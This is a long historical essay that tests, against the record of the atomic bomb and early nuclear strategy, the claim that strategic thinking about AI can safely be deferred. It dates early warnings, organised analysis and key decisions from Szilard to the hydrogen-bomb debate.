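# Did strategic thinking arrive in time? Nuclear weapons, spaceflight, biotechnology, the internet and AI

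## The question and how history can answer it

AI strategy is the study of how governments, companies and researchers should prepare for very capable AI systems, including which dangers to guard against, which rules to write, and when. Its researchers don't have time to study every open question, and they disagree about which ones can wait. In early 2026 one of them, Owen Cotton-Barratt, defended waiting with a comparison to spaceflight. Cotton-Barratt wrote that people living before the industrial revolution might reasonably have predicted "a lot more capacity for thinking about space strategy" by the time anyone travelled to the Moon.

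The remark comes from the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with limited means. Cotton-Barratt made it in the comments on Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar's *Which questions can't we punt?* (2026), which Lizka Vaintrob posted on 23 February. The philosopher Toby Ord had raised doubts about the essay, and Cotton-Barratt answered with the Moon comparison. Ord's next reply, which opens by thanking "Owen", was online by 12 March, so the remark was made between those dates.

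The comparison rests on the idea that easier things tend to happen before much harder ones. Very fast technological change brings progress in many directions at once, so by the time the hardest things people want to do become possible, easier ones have been possible for a long while. Cotton-Barratt claimed that once a sensible thing has become very easy, it is a fairly safe bet that someone will do it, but did not assume that people do it as soon as they can. Flying to the Moon is very hard and thinking carefully about spaceflight is much easier, so a person in 1750 could have expected the thinking to come first. The record of spaceflight since 1946 can show whether it did.

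For AI, the comparison supports a practical recommendation to leave some strategic questions for later. AI systems may before long do a great deal of strategic research themselves. If they do, a person who spends this year working out how to share out distant galaxies, or which laws should govern life alongside superintelligent machines, will probably have added very little. Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar therefore favour "punting" such questions to later reasoners, human or AI, who should be able to answer them better. They make exceptions for questions that bear on decisions people will face soon, and they would still put a little effort into rough first answers to the rest, in case they have misjudged what can wait. Much present work on distant questions is wasted if their expectation is right, but if it is wrong, people will face some very large decisions without having thought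 them through. Nobody can test that expectation on AI in advance, but there are dated records of how societies met other technologies with enormous consequences.

### Having capacity and using it

The Moon remark is about capacity, but deferral needs more than capacity. A society's general capacity is its overall ability to analyse a new technology, including its trained people, institutions, data, methods and tools. This indisputably grew enormously between the eighteenth century and the Moon landing of 1969. Applied analysis is the use of that capacity to study one technology's implications, by people with the time and resources to do so. A country can have ten thousand engineers without employing any of them to study how a new technology will affect the people who live with it.

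Applied analysis can fall short of general capacity for ordinary reasons. Nobody pays for the analysis, the people who could do it have better-rewarded work, or the organisation with the relevant knowledge would rather not ask the question. Ord raised a version of this worry about AI. An "intelligence explosion", a burst of progress in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, might take place inside one company that never sets its systems to work on strategy. There would then be huge general capacity and almost no applied analysis. Cotton-Barratt thought this unlikely because tools for strategic thinking are an obvious thing to build and plenty of people will want them. This argument depends on how readily general capacity turns into applied analysis, and history offers some evidence on that.

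Applied analysis can also be done in time and change nothing. Its reach means whether it got to the people who made the decision and whether they considered it. Technology assessment is the formal study of a new technology's effects before society commits to it. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on managing environmental and safety hazards, such studies have rarely informed decisions in advance. Assessors have drifted towards easier questions, or the assessment has become just a procedural requirement.

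The same article describes a subtler failure, which the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters identified in fisheries. Nobody knows exactly how large a catch a fishery can sustain. Political pressure leads officials to choose optimistic estimates, so fleets overfish despite laws and institutions meant to restrain them. More analysis would not obviously help, because the decision-makers already have the analysis and interpret its uncertainty in the way that suits them.

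### The dilemma of control

An older argument gives a different reason to expect good thinking to come late. David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston, made it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Croy (1996) reconstructs it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know what those effects are or will be and are able to change the technology. Collingridge argued that these two conditions are seldom met at the same time. Early on, the technology is easy to change but its effects are unknown, and by the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

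Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have changed the car's design or how they used it, but nobody could have foreseen the polluted air, the lead in petrol, the drain on oil or the ways cars would change social life. These effects are obvious today, but changing them would take decades.

Lock-in, the process by which an early choice becomes too expensive or too entrenched to change, happens between those two points. Collingridge traced it to interdependence. Technologies come to rely on one another, so changing one means changing many. A different kind of car needs different fuel, and the new fuel needs filling stations and mechanics who understand it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts more weight on politics. Once a technology is widely used, people and firms have an interest in keeping it, and they resist control even after the harm is clear.

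Collingridge thought that trying to predict better was hopeless. He proposed that people instead favor decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply and fixed at little cost. He conceded that keeping options open is expensive, and Croy thought this concession defeated the proposal. Someone in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not estimate the cost of monitoring it either, and so could not tell which design was the most correctable or how much correctability was worth paying for. When time is short, as it was in the race to the Moon, people may also reasonably settle for less correctability. If Croy is right, even a policy of staying flexible depends on some prediction, so somebody has to attempt the analysis early, even if it is rough.

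The dilemma is also weaker than its fame suggests. Genus and Stirling (2018) found in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on responsible innovation cite Collingridge far more than they engage with his argument, which may help explain why the starkest version keeps circulating. Croy objected that knowledge comes by degrees. A forecaster in 1990 could say much more about the consequences of the electric car than anyone in 1908 could say about those of the car itself, even though the electric car was in some ways new.

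*Social Control of Technological Risks* draws on several decades of regulation to make the same point. Many new technologies do their harm through known pollutants and materials, so regulators could understand the danger early, but control still came late. Manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before anyone started cleaning them up, and advocates of regulation often failed in their first one or two attempts. The article counts these cases as successes only if the damage does not become sudden or irreversible in the meantime. A ten-year lag may be tolerable for a pollutant that disperses but ruinous for one that never does. The article finds risks hardest to manage where the mechanism of harm is newly discovered, where the effects depend on how people and politics respond, or where the technology is a broad and loosely defined capability.

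Considered alongside the Moon remark, the dilemma shows that deferring a question has a drawback. Waiting brings knowledge, and perhaps far more capacity to reason with it, but people lose control as they wait. Deferring a question is therefore safe only if no decision that depends on the answer locks in before the answer comes. Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar accept this and list "Which earlier actions will be hard to reverse?" among the questions to study now. Whether people can recognise such actions beforehand remains an open question.

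### Four dates

Four dates allow us to compare very different technologies. The first warning is the earliest documented statement of an implication that later proved important. The start of organised analysis is the year in which applied analysis began, such as the work of a funded group assigned to the question rather than a scientist's letter to a newspaper. A key decision is a choice about the technology that was hard or impossible to reverse, and most technologies have several. The last date is the first action on the analysis, the year in which someone with authority changed a law, a design or a plan because of it, though some analyses never led to action.

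The central measurement is the number of years between the start of organised analysis and the key decision. This gap is a lead if the analysis began first and a lag if the decision came first.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose chemists discover a harmless drug that lets people live on two hours' sleep. In 1950 a physician warns in a medical journal that employers will expect longer working days and that nobody will be able to afford to refuse the drug. In 1955 the government allows shops to sell it without a prescription. Factories move to longer shifts, and rents rise to match the higher wages, until a ban would bankrupt half the country. In 1958 a university opens an institute with six salaried researchers to study the drug's effects on work. In 1967 parliament, citing the institute's findings, gives employees a legal right to refuse the drug.

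| Event | Year | Distance from the key decision |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1950 | 5 years before |
| Key decision (open sale) | 1955 | |
| Start of organised analysis | 1958 | 3 years after: a lag of 3 |
| First action on the analysis | 1967 | 12 years after |

Someone saw the problem five years before the key decision, but applied analysis still came three years after it. Even if the country had twice as many doctors and economists in 1955 as in 1940, none of them had the job of thinking about the drug, so general capacity was not the obstacle.

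A second key decision comes in 1964, when the education ministry lengthens the school day to fit parents' new hours, and builds and hires accordingly. The institute of 1958 has a lead of six years on that decision. If the ministry's officials never opened the institute's reports, it still has that lead but no reach.

Different patterns of dates point to different causes of failure. If no warning came before the key decision, that fits Collingridge's explanation that people at the time could not see far enough ahead. If a warning came early but analysis came late, this suggests that people had the general capacity for analysis but did not use it. If analysis came years before the decision but no one acted until long afterwards, either the analysis did not reach the people who could act on it or the analysts could not overcome opposing interests.

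Some of these causes count more heavily against deferral than others. A large increase in the power to reason might well fix a failure of foresight, at least where people lacked thought more than experience. It would do much less for a society that doesn't use its analysts or read their work. So a history in which people mostly failed to foresee problems would damage the case for deferral less than one in which they foresaw them and did not act. The best evidence for deferral would be strategic thinking that came long before it was needed and reached the people making decisions, especially if this happened without anyone making a special effort.

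The method has weaknesses that careful dating does not remove. One is that hindsight picks out the warnings that came true. In the 1970s many students of risk treated civilian nuclear power as the leading example of a catastrophic danger that normal methods of analysis could not handle, and Collingridge considered it the clearest case of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports no projected radiation deaths from the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. For Chernobyl in 1986, it reports roughly 35 deaths soon after the accident and about 4,000 projected deaths from later cancers, a disaster but far short of the cataclysm many expected. If reactors had failed more often, those writers would now be famous for a first warning. People at the time hear sound and unsound warnings together, so dating only the sound ones makes them look easier to spot than they were.

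The choice of cases also introduces a bias. Historians study nuclear weapons, spaceflight, genetic engineering and the internet because they are famous, and trouble is one thing that makes a technology famous. Historians have less to write about when analysts did their work in time and nothing went wrong. Civil aviation, with its long decline in fatal accidents, may be closer to such a case. Famous cases therefore probably make late analysis look more common than it is, although genetic engineering is famous partly because scientists stopped to think beforehand. Even without this bias, a handful of technologies would be too few to estimate reliably how often analysis comes late.

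Finally, deciding which decision was "key" takes judgement. In the invented example, the same institute is three years late for the sale of the drug and six years early for the school day. A historian could also argue that the real commitment came when the manufacturer built its factory, before 1955, which would make the lag longer. A lead or lag is meaningful only if the account names the decision it is measured against and gives a reason to think that decision was hard to reverse. If two decisions have a fair claim to be the key one, the account should give both numbers.

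## The atomic bomb, 1933 to 1946: early foresight with little influence

The first warning about atomic bombs came twelve years before anyone used one. In September 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, read that Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, had dismissed power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard later recalled that he was crossing a street when he saw how Rutherford might be wrong. If a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, could split an atom and release two more neutrons, each of those could split another atom, and the reaction would multiply. Fission, the splitting of nuclei that makes a bomb possible, was discovered five years later (Bernstein 1987, *Leo Szilard*). Szilard saw the military implications because he had read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*, a 1913 novel in which atomic weapons favour the attacker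 so heavily that nations form a world government to control them.

In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and in 1936 he gave it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Katja Grace studied his efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and interviewed Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein said that the patent assumed a nuclear process nobody had observed, and that Szilard planned to start looking for it among the wrong elements. Szilard's warning proved sound, but Wellerstein called him "half-crank and half-visionary" and saw no good reason for anyone in 1934 to believe him. MIRI's *New report*, which announced Grace's findings in 2015, leaves open whether Szilard wanted the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military, and concludes that it did neither.

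### From warning to weapon

That changed when the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), three other physicists independently thought of the chain reaction within about a week of the news becoming public. Szilard tried to keep them quiet. Enrico Fermi, one of the three, wanted to publish but gave way when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him in March 1939. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in Paris, refused to keep quiet and published in March and April. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and their war office started a project immediately afterwards.

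In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb. Their famous letter produced only a small advisory committee. The American programme spent about $15 million in the three years to late 1942 and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. Wellerstein told Grace that some other part of the government would probably have set up a similar committee without the letter, and that the push to build a bomb came from Britain.

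Two refugee physicists in Britain, Frisch and Peierls (1940), calculated in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that a bomb might need only about a pound of uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that fissions most readily. Earlier estimates had run to tons. They also discussed strategy, although they disclaimed any competence in it. They wrote that no shelter could protect people on a large scale, so if Germany had the weapon, "the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb". They therefore argued that Britain should start production quickly, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb. They also warned that radioactive material carried on the wind would kill many civilians, which might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use.

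This is the central idea of nuclear deterrence, five years before there was a bomb. The memorandum does not discuss what would happen once rival countries held such counter-threats permanently, or who might control the weapon after the war. It focuses on Germany and a danger that seemed very close.

The British government responded by setting up the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists who spent about a year finding out whether the bomb would work. In July 1941 they reported that it would (MAUD Committee, 1941). They predicted that each bomb would have the destructive effect of 1,800 tons of TNT, that a £5 million plant could supply three a month, and that the material for the first would be ready by the end of 1943.

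The Hiroshima bomb of August 1945 had a yield of about 13,000 tons according to Ord, and about 15,000 according to *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr 2005). That is seven or eight times what the committee's summary suggested. Ord puts the predicted energy at 3,600 tons, which makes the underestimate only about fourfold. His figure for the prediction is probably higher than the summary's because his measures energy and the summary's measures damage. Either way, the committee's estimate was close enough for military planning.

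The cost estimate of £5 million, then $20 million, was much worse. Ord reckons the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times that. The estimated running cost of each bomb was about 70 times too low. Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of the American government's wartime research, came closer in late 1942. He forecast $400 million for the whole project, which ended up costing about $2 billion.

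The low estimate may have helped persuade American officials to pursue the bomb. By 1941 they had more or less concluded that it would take too much effort to be worth attempting during the war. Wellerstein credits the British report with changing their minds by arguing that building one might not be very hard for the United States. An accurate figure of nearly a billion dollars for the uranium plants alone would have made that case harder to argue.

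Even good news about the project was slow to reach the people working on it. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American committee, filed the British report without showing it to his scientists, and they learned of it only after the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to ask why nobody had replied. Bush, however, had received a draft in July 1941, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. He took control of the research that autumn, and by late 1942 the government had committed to full production under the army.

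Only one sentence in the MAUD report is strategic. It says the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended before the bombs were ready, since "no nation would care to risk being caught without" such a weapon. So the committee had seen the logic of an arms race by July 1941, and used it as a reason to build the bomb.

### Policy without the scientists

On 9 October 1941 Bush briefed Roosevelt at the White House on the British findings. According to Ord, he also mentioned that scientists in Britain advised on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt decided against that arrangement for the United States and reserved policy for a small group of senior officials. Bush then told the scientists to stay out of policy, even in conversation, and to get on with building the bomb.

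A few months later, *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (Bush, 1942) listed the five people who were dealing with "general policy" and "international relations": Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall, the chemist James Conant and Bush himself, an engineer. Science was represented, but the physicists who understood the weapon best had no official part in deciding what to do about it.

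Ord considers this a large mistake. He thinks the government could have commissioned written advice from the scientists without promising to follow it, as it did with the research institute RAND during the Cold War. Between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists worked on the project. The United States had never had so much general capacity in nuclear physics, but almost none of it went into analyzing how the bomb would affect relations between countries.

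The five officials didn't fill the gap. On 22 September 1944 Roosevelt called Bush in and began discussing postwar arrangements with Britain that he had never raised with his American advisers. The next day, in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush wrote that he and Conant were not the president's normal advisers on international relations and that Roosevelt had never asked them to be. Bush thought the subject deserved "some of the best possible minds" and feared that the president was going ahead without them.

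Roosevelt had also asked whether the United States should use the bomb against Japan or test it at full scale at home and then only threaten to use it. Bush replied that the question needed very careful discussion but could wait for quite some time. Roosevelt agreed, less than eleven months before the bomb destroyed Hiroshima.

Another *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), dated 25 September, records a conversation between Bush and Stimson. Bush feared that if Britain and America tried to keep the bomb to themselves, the Soviet Union would make its own extraordinary efforts in secret, which might lead to a clash in perhaps twenty years. He wanted free scientific exchange among all countries and a serious study of international control. Stimson agreed that someone should explore control, but he was very pessimistic about holding Roosevelt's attention for long enough and had neither the strength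 nor the time to work the subject out himself. Also in late September, Bush and Conant sent Stimson a memorandum warning that secrecy would not work in the long run. By October, according to The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Biological Warfare* (2012), Bush and Conant were openly studying how to regulate biological weapons, partly as a secret trial run for the rules they hoped to recommend for the atomic bomb.

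### Bohr's proposal and the Hyde Park agreement

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had reached similar conclusions after escaping from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learning of the project in England. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) quotes his memorandum of 3 July 1944, which warned that without an agreement on control, "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". Bohr wanted the Allies to consult the Soviet Union before they used the bomb, while they were still fighting on the same side. He hoped that dealing with a common danger would build trust on other matters too. In March 1945 he added that production would soon become simpler and that any agreement would have to open factories and laboratories to international inspection.

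In mid-September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and initialled a short agreement. The copy that Churchill later gave to Stimson, in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, states that the suggestion of informing the world about the project, with a view to international control, "is not accepted". A further clause, which appears in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, orders enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Roosevelt initialled both clauses, which makes it hard to accept Ord's account that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, that Roosevelt sent him to persuade Churchill, and that Churchill then blocked the plan.

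A few days afterwards, Bush (1944), in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, noted that Roosevelt had briefly seen Bohr and listened to him, but was worried about security and wanted to know whether anyone trusted Bohr. Bohr may well have left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had succeeded. According to a study by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, summarised by Langosco (2022) in *Linkpost*, Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed about approaching the Soviets and expected Churchill to come round. If so, Roosevelt was either being charming or changed his mind within weeks. Either way, Bohr did not win Roosevelt's lasting support, and Churchill was not the only obstacle.

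Bush's memo also shows how badly the ideas circulated. Bush believed that Bohr wanted to use the bomb as a threat against Germany, and then have Britain and America jointly control it and maintain the peace. That is close to the opposite of Bohr's July memorandum, in which he asked for common security "without excluding any nation". Bush was arguing for nearly the same thing as Bohr that week, apparently without knowing it.

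The Allies would probably have lost little by following the plan. Soviet spies had passed a summary of the MAUD report to Moscow in September 1941, around the time American scientists first learned what was in it. The Soviet Union would therefore have gained few technical secrets from an approach, though it would have learned that its allies were willing to talk. Ord doubts that anyone can say how far this would have helped avoid the Cold War.

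### The last attempts, 1944 to 1945

The scientists at the Chicago laboratory had less to do once the main reactors were running elsewhere, and some began to think about the future. In November 1944 a committee there under Zay Jeffries, an industrial metallurgist, warned of an arms race and called for international control in a report on the prospects of nuclear science. In March 1945 Szilard wrote Roosevelt a memorandum on the same danger, and Einstein wrote to the president asking him to see Szilard, according to CERN Courier. Roosevelt died in April, before Szilard could deliver the memorandum.

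In the *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), dated 25 April, Stimson told the new president, Harry Truman, that the weapon would be ready within four months and that the United States could not expect to remain the only country able to build it. Stimson then formed the Interim Committee to advise on the bomb. Its records, in Truman Library's *The Decision to Drop the Atomic Bomb*, begin on 9 May, three months before Hiroshima. The committee was the first official American body set up specifically to consider what the bomb would mean.

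In discussing the long term, its members recognised that another country, presumably Russia, would eventually have atomic weapons, and they considered exchanging peaceful research under a system of inspection. They spent less time on the immediate question of whether a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender, which Atomic Archive says they discussed over lunch. They rejected the idea because the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and the weapon would lose its shock value. They recommended dropping the bomb without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

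On 11 June a group of Chicago scientists led by the physicist James Franck completed a report that objected to a surprise attack on a Japanese city. The Franck report linked this objection to the control of fissionable materials after the war, because a country that had used the bomb without warning would find it hard to persuade others to trust its proposals for a ban. The Interim Committee had already reached its view at the end of May, but it asked its panel of four scientists, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, to look again for a non-lethal demonstration. In their recommendations of 16 June, reprinted in Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, the four acknowledged an obligation to help save American lives and reluctantly concluded that no demonstration would be enough.

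Keeping scientists away from policy only partly explains the outcome. When officials finally asked four of the most eminent scientists for advice, the four endorsed what the officials already intended. Other scientists disagreed with them and with one another. Most thought that using the bomb would set a terrible precedent, but Teller suggested in July that seeing its effects might make people more determined to prevent nuclear war. An earlier and wider discussion would have aired these arguments properly, but it might have ended with the same recommendation.

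In early July Szilard made one more attempt, circulating a petition that asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed it. He then softened the text to attract more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 17 July and has 69 co-signers. It asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had first had a chance to surrender on terms made public in detail, and to weigh the danger of an arms race. Military authorities stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge, another of the project's sites, because it implied that a usable weapon existed.

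Accounts differ on how the petition got lost. Ord writes that it went through James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who opposed it. According to the Nuclear Museum, it went from Szilard to Compton, then to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, then to General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the project. Groves did not forward it to Stimson's office until August. Stimson was away in Europe with Truman, and an assistant marked the petition "Secret" and filed it. The museum's version seems more likely, since Szilard had argued with Byrnes at an earlier meeting and the two episodes are easy to confuse. Groves also had no wish to help. On 4 July, according to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, he had written to Churchill's science adviser seeking material to use against Szilard.

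### Could a test burn the atmosphere?

Experts quickly took up another question about the bomb. In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer, Teller and a few colleagues were studying whether a fission explosion could set off a much larger one based on fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Teller noticed that either kind of bomb would create heat without precedent on Earth. In theory, this heat might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the sea that might spread until it had burned the whole planet.

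Not everyone in the group took the idea seriously, but Oppenheimer did and told Compton, his superior. Compton later recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis than to run a chance" of ending humanity. The group immediately did further calculations, which convinced Teller and the rest that the reaction could not sustain itself and had seemed possible only because Teller's first assumptions were so cautious.

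Ord gives the scientists credit for checking, but objects to the conditions they worked under. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review. The people doing the calculations wanted the bomb to work, and a handful of them decided a question that affected everyone alive. Ord thinks the project could at least have appointed a separate team to repeat the analysis and a "red team" to make the best case for stopping. German scientists also worried about a runaway reaction. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg never gave him a final answer on whether fission would stay under control.

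Ord doubts the American answer because of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Scientists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, predicted a yield of about 5 megatons, and the actual yield was about three times that. They had worked on this calculation for longer than on the ignition problem, with better knowledge of fusion, and still made a serious mistake. Ord argues that, with human survival at stake, the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1 per cent, and that Castle Bravo makes it hard to believe that it was.

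The comparison is useful but has limits. For Castle Bravo in 1954, the scientists had to predict the bomb's yield, whereas in 1942 they needed to know only whether a reaction would fall short of sustaining itself. If it fell far enough short, an error of a factor of three would have been harmless. But the Castle Bravo error came from a false assumption about the fuel, not from faulty arithmetic, and a safety margin protects much less against a process that nobody has included in the calculation. Outside reviewers might have caught such an omission.

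The timing of the ignition check was excellent. It came three years before the first test, and the people who would have had to stop the project heard the result immediately. But conditions were unusually favourable, because the question was one of physics, the project already employed the right physicists, and the reassuring answer required nobody to change a plan. Bohr, by contrast, was asking two governments at war to give up a secret and a military advantage.

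### The proposals of 1946

After Hiroshima, international control briefly became a respectable idea, even among military men. In September 1945 Bush told Truman that "down one path lies a secret arms race on atomic energy" and that the other led to collaboration. He argued that holding the bomb in reserve during negotiations gave the United States no real leverage, because everyone knew the country could not use it.

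In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a public power administrator, turned the idea of international control into a plan. An international body would control the raw materials for fission and run every dangerous nuclear activity itself, so that countries would have nothing to compete over. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. The Baruch Plan added punishments that no great power could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan.

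*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews several explanations for the plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the plan in detail, blame growing Cold War tension, governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. These explanations are fairly compatible. The Soviet Union had just seen the United States, its wartime ally, develop the bomb in secret and use it, so it had reason to distrust an offer under which the United States would disarm last. The Soviet government had also expanded its own bomb programme immediately after Hiroshima, so by 1946 it had a larger programme to give up.

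Bohr had wanted to talk before any of this happened, but even that might not have saved the plan. A study from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, quoted in the discussion under Langosco's summary, found that better-informed policymaking would probably not have produced international control in 1945 or 1946, and that only "radically different historical circumstances" would have. On that view, even excellent and timely analysis could not have removed a conflict of interests.

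### Did the foresight change anything?

In her study for MIRI, Grace credits Szilard with several correct predictions and finds that his secrecy campaign probably slowed the German project, although German scientists were so far behind for other reasons that this may have made little difference. Ord, whose conclusions overlap with Grace's, gives the best example of this secrecy. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists had got this measurement wrong and kept relying on heavy water, which was scarce and whose main source the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Soviet physicists published the correct figure in an American journal in 1940, apparently without any German noticing, so publishing Fermi's measurement might not have helped Germany either.

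Ord concludes that the atomic scientists had significant foresight and some notable successes, but did not obviously do good on balance. Burja and Lerangis draw a harsher conclusion from the same history: prestige, access and good arguments are not enough, and only the people who make decisions can reliably affect them. Langosco accepts a weaker claim, that would-be advisers need to understand the institutions they are trying to influence. The weaker claim fits the history better, because scientists without any formal power changed the course of events in 1940 and 1941. Frisch and Peierls started the British programme with a memorandum, and Oliphant helped to transform the American one by flying to the United States.

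Both of those interventions urged governments to build the bomb, which they were inclined to do anyway in a war against Germany. Warnings from equally distinguished people had very little influence when they recommended openness, delay or restraint, which would have hindered the war effort. Einstein came to regret his own part. In 1947 he said that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb.

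### The four dates

Two decisions could each be considered the key one, so the table counts from both. The commitment to full production in late 1942 created the factories and the expertise. The first use of the bomb in August 1945 showed every government that such a weapon was possible.

| Event | Date | From the production decision (late 1942) | From first use (August 1945) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning: Szilard's chain reaction | September 1933 | 9 years before | 12 years before |
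| Start of organised analysis: Interim Committee | May 1945 | about 2½ years after | 3 months before |
| First action on the analysis: American control proposal | June 1946 | about 3½ years after | 10 months after |

Truman followed the Interim Committee's advice on Japan, but that advice confirmed an existing plan, so the first action in the table is the proposal to the United Nations.

These dates suggest that the capacity for strategic thinking existed but went unused, most clearly after 1941, when Roosevelt and Bush discouraged the scientists from thinking about policy. For the years before fission was discovered, lack of knowledge is a better explanation. If officials were right to ignore the patent, it would be fairer to date the first warning from 1939 or 1940.

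The start of organised analysis is also debatable. Counting from the Jeffries committee in November 1944 lengthens the lead over first use to nine months and shortens the lag behind the production decision to about two years. Counting from the MAUD Committee in 1940 would turn that lag into a two-year lead, but its members were asked to find out whether a bomb would work, not what the world would be like afterwards.

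## Nuclear strategy, 1946 to 1983: a discipline built while the arsenal grew

In February 1946, four months before Baruch took the American control plan to the United Nations, five scholars at Yale finished a draft of *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), a book about a world in which several countries had the bomb. Frederick Dunn, who directed Yale's Institute of International Studies, complained in the introduction that most political analysts had fallen silent after "a few early flights of fancy". The book covers how countries might control the bomb and what armed forces would be for if control failed.

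Bernard Brodie, a specialist in naval history, wrote the military chapters. Oppenheimer had called the bomb a weapon for aggressors. In *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) replied that this was true only if the aggressor had no reason to fear retaliation. Even certain victory would be worthless to a country that expected to lose its own cities, he argued, and a good chance of retaliation would be enough to deter it. The military establishment had existed to win wars, Brodie wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

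Frisch and Peierls had seen the value of a counter-threat in 1940, and Brodie worked out what it would require. The bombs and their carriers would have to survive the first attack, so Brodie wanted them dispersed over many large reservations, underground where possible, with their own communications and no dependence on the cities. If that force was safe, it would matter relatively little which side had more bombs. Brodie also saw that deterrence might fail in a war that began without atomic weapons, because each side might strike first for fear that the other was about to use them.

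Some of Brodie's work has aged badly. He expected large armies to go on fighting after the cities had been destroyed, and he saw only a small role for the Navy, although submarines later became the safest place to keep a retaliatory force. Still, Arms Control Wonk (2014), a blog on nuclear policy, judged that nobody was more prescient. The economist Jacob Viner had made similar points in 1945, but an essay in The New York Review of Books says he apparently then dropped the subject, while Brodie worked on it for the rest of his life.

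A surviving copy of the book's draft, dated 25 March 1946, is marked as the property of General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, though that doesn't prove he read it. Brodie saw no public sign that American commanders had begun to think in atomic terms. They were still planning for a small peacetime force that would expand slowly once a war had started.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

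The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Within weeks American officials were considering a crash programme to build the "Super", a bomb powered by the fusion reaction that Teller and Oppenheimer had discussed in 1942. The four scientists who had advised on Hiroshima had already opposed developing it. Compton wrote to Henry Wallace on their behalf in September 1945, explaining that they would rather lose a war than win it by causing an enormous human disaster.

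Lilienthal now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the bomb programme. The commission put the question to its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer. They met on 29 and 30 October, and all eight members present opposed the crash programme. But in the same report they asked for more fissionable material and for atomic weapons suited to the battlefield (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

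The committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years. But theory alone could not show whether a design would work, so exploring the weapon meant building and testing it. Once designers solved ignition, they could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding cheap deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The committee expected that a Super small enough for an aircraft to carry would devastate hundreds of square miles. No military target was that big, so the weapon would mainly kill civilians.

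Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They argued that if the Soviet Union built and used a Super anyway, the American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi preferred to make renunciation conditional on the Soviet response. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed that countries pledge not to develop it. They thought that even without inspectors, other countries would probably detect the test that any developer would need.

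Supporters and opponents of the Super disagreed about whether a much bigger bomb added anything to deterrence. Brodie's reasoning implied that it added little, provided that enough atomic bombs survived an attack. Supporters feared that a Soviet monopoly on the weapon would frighten America's allies and embolden Moscow, whatever the calculations showed.

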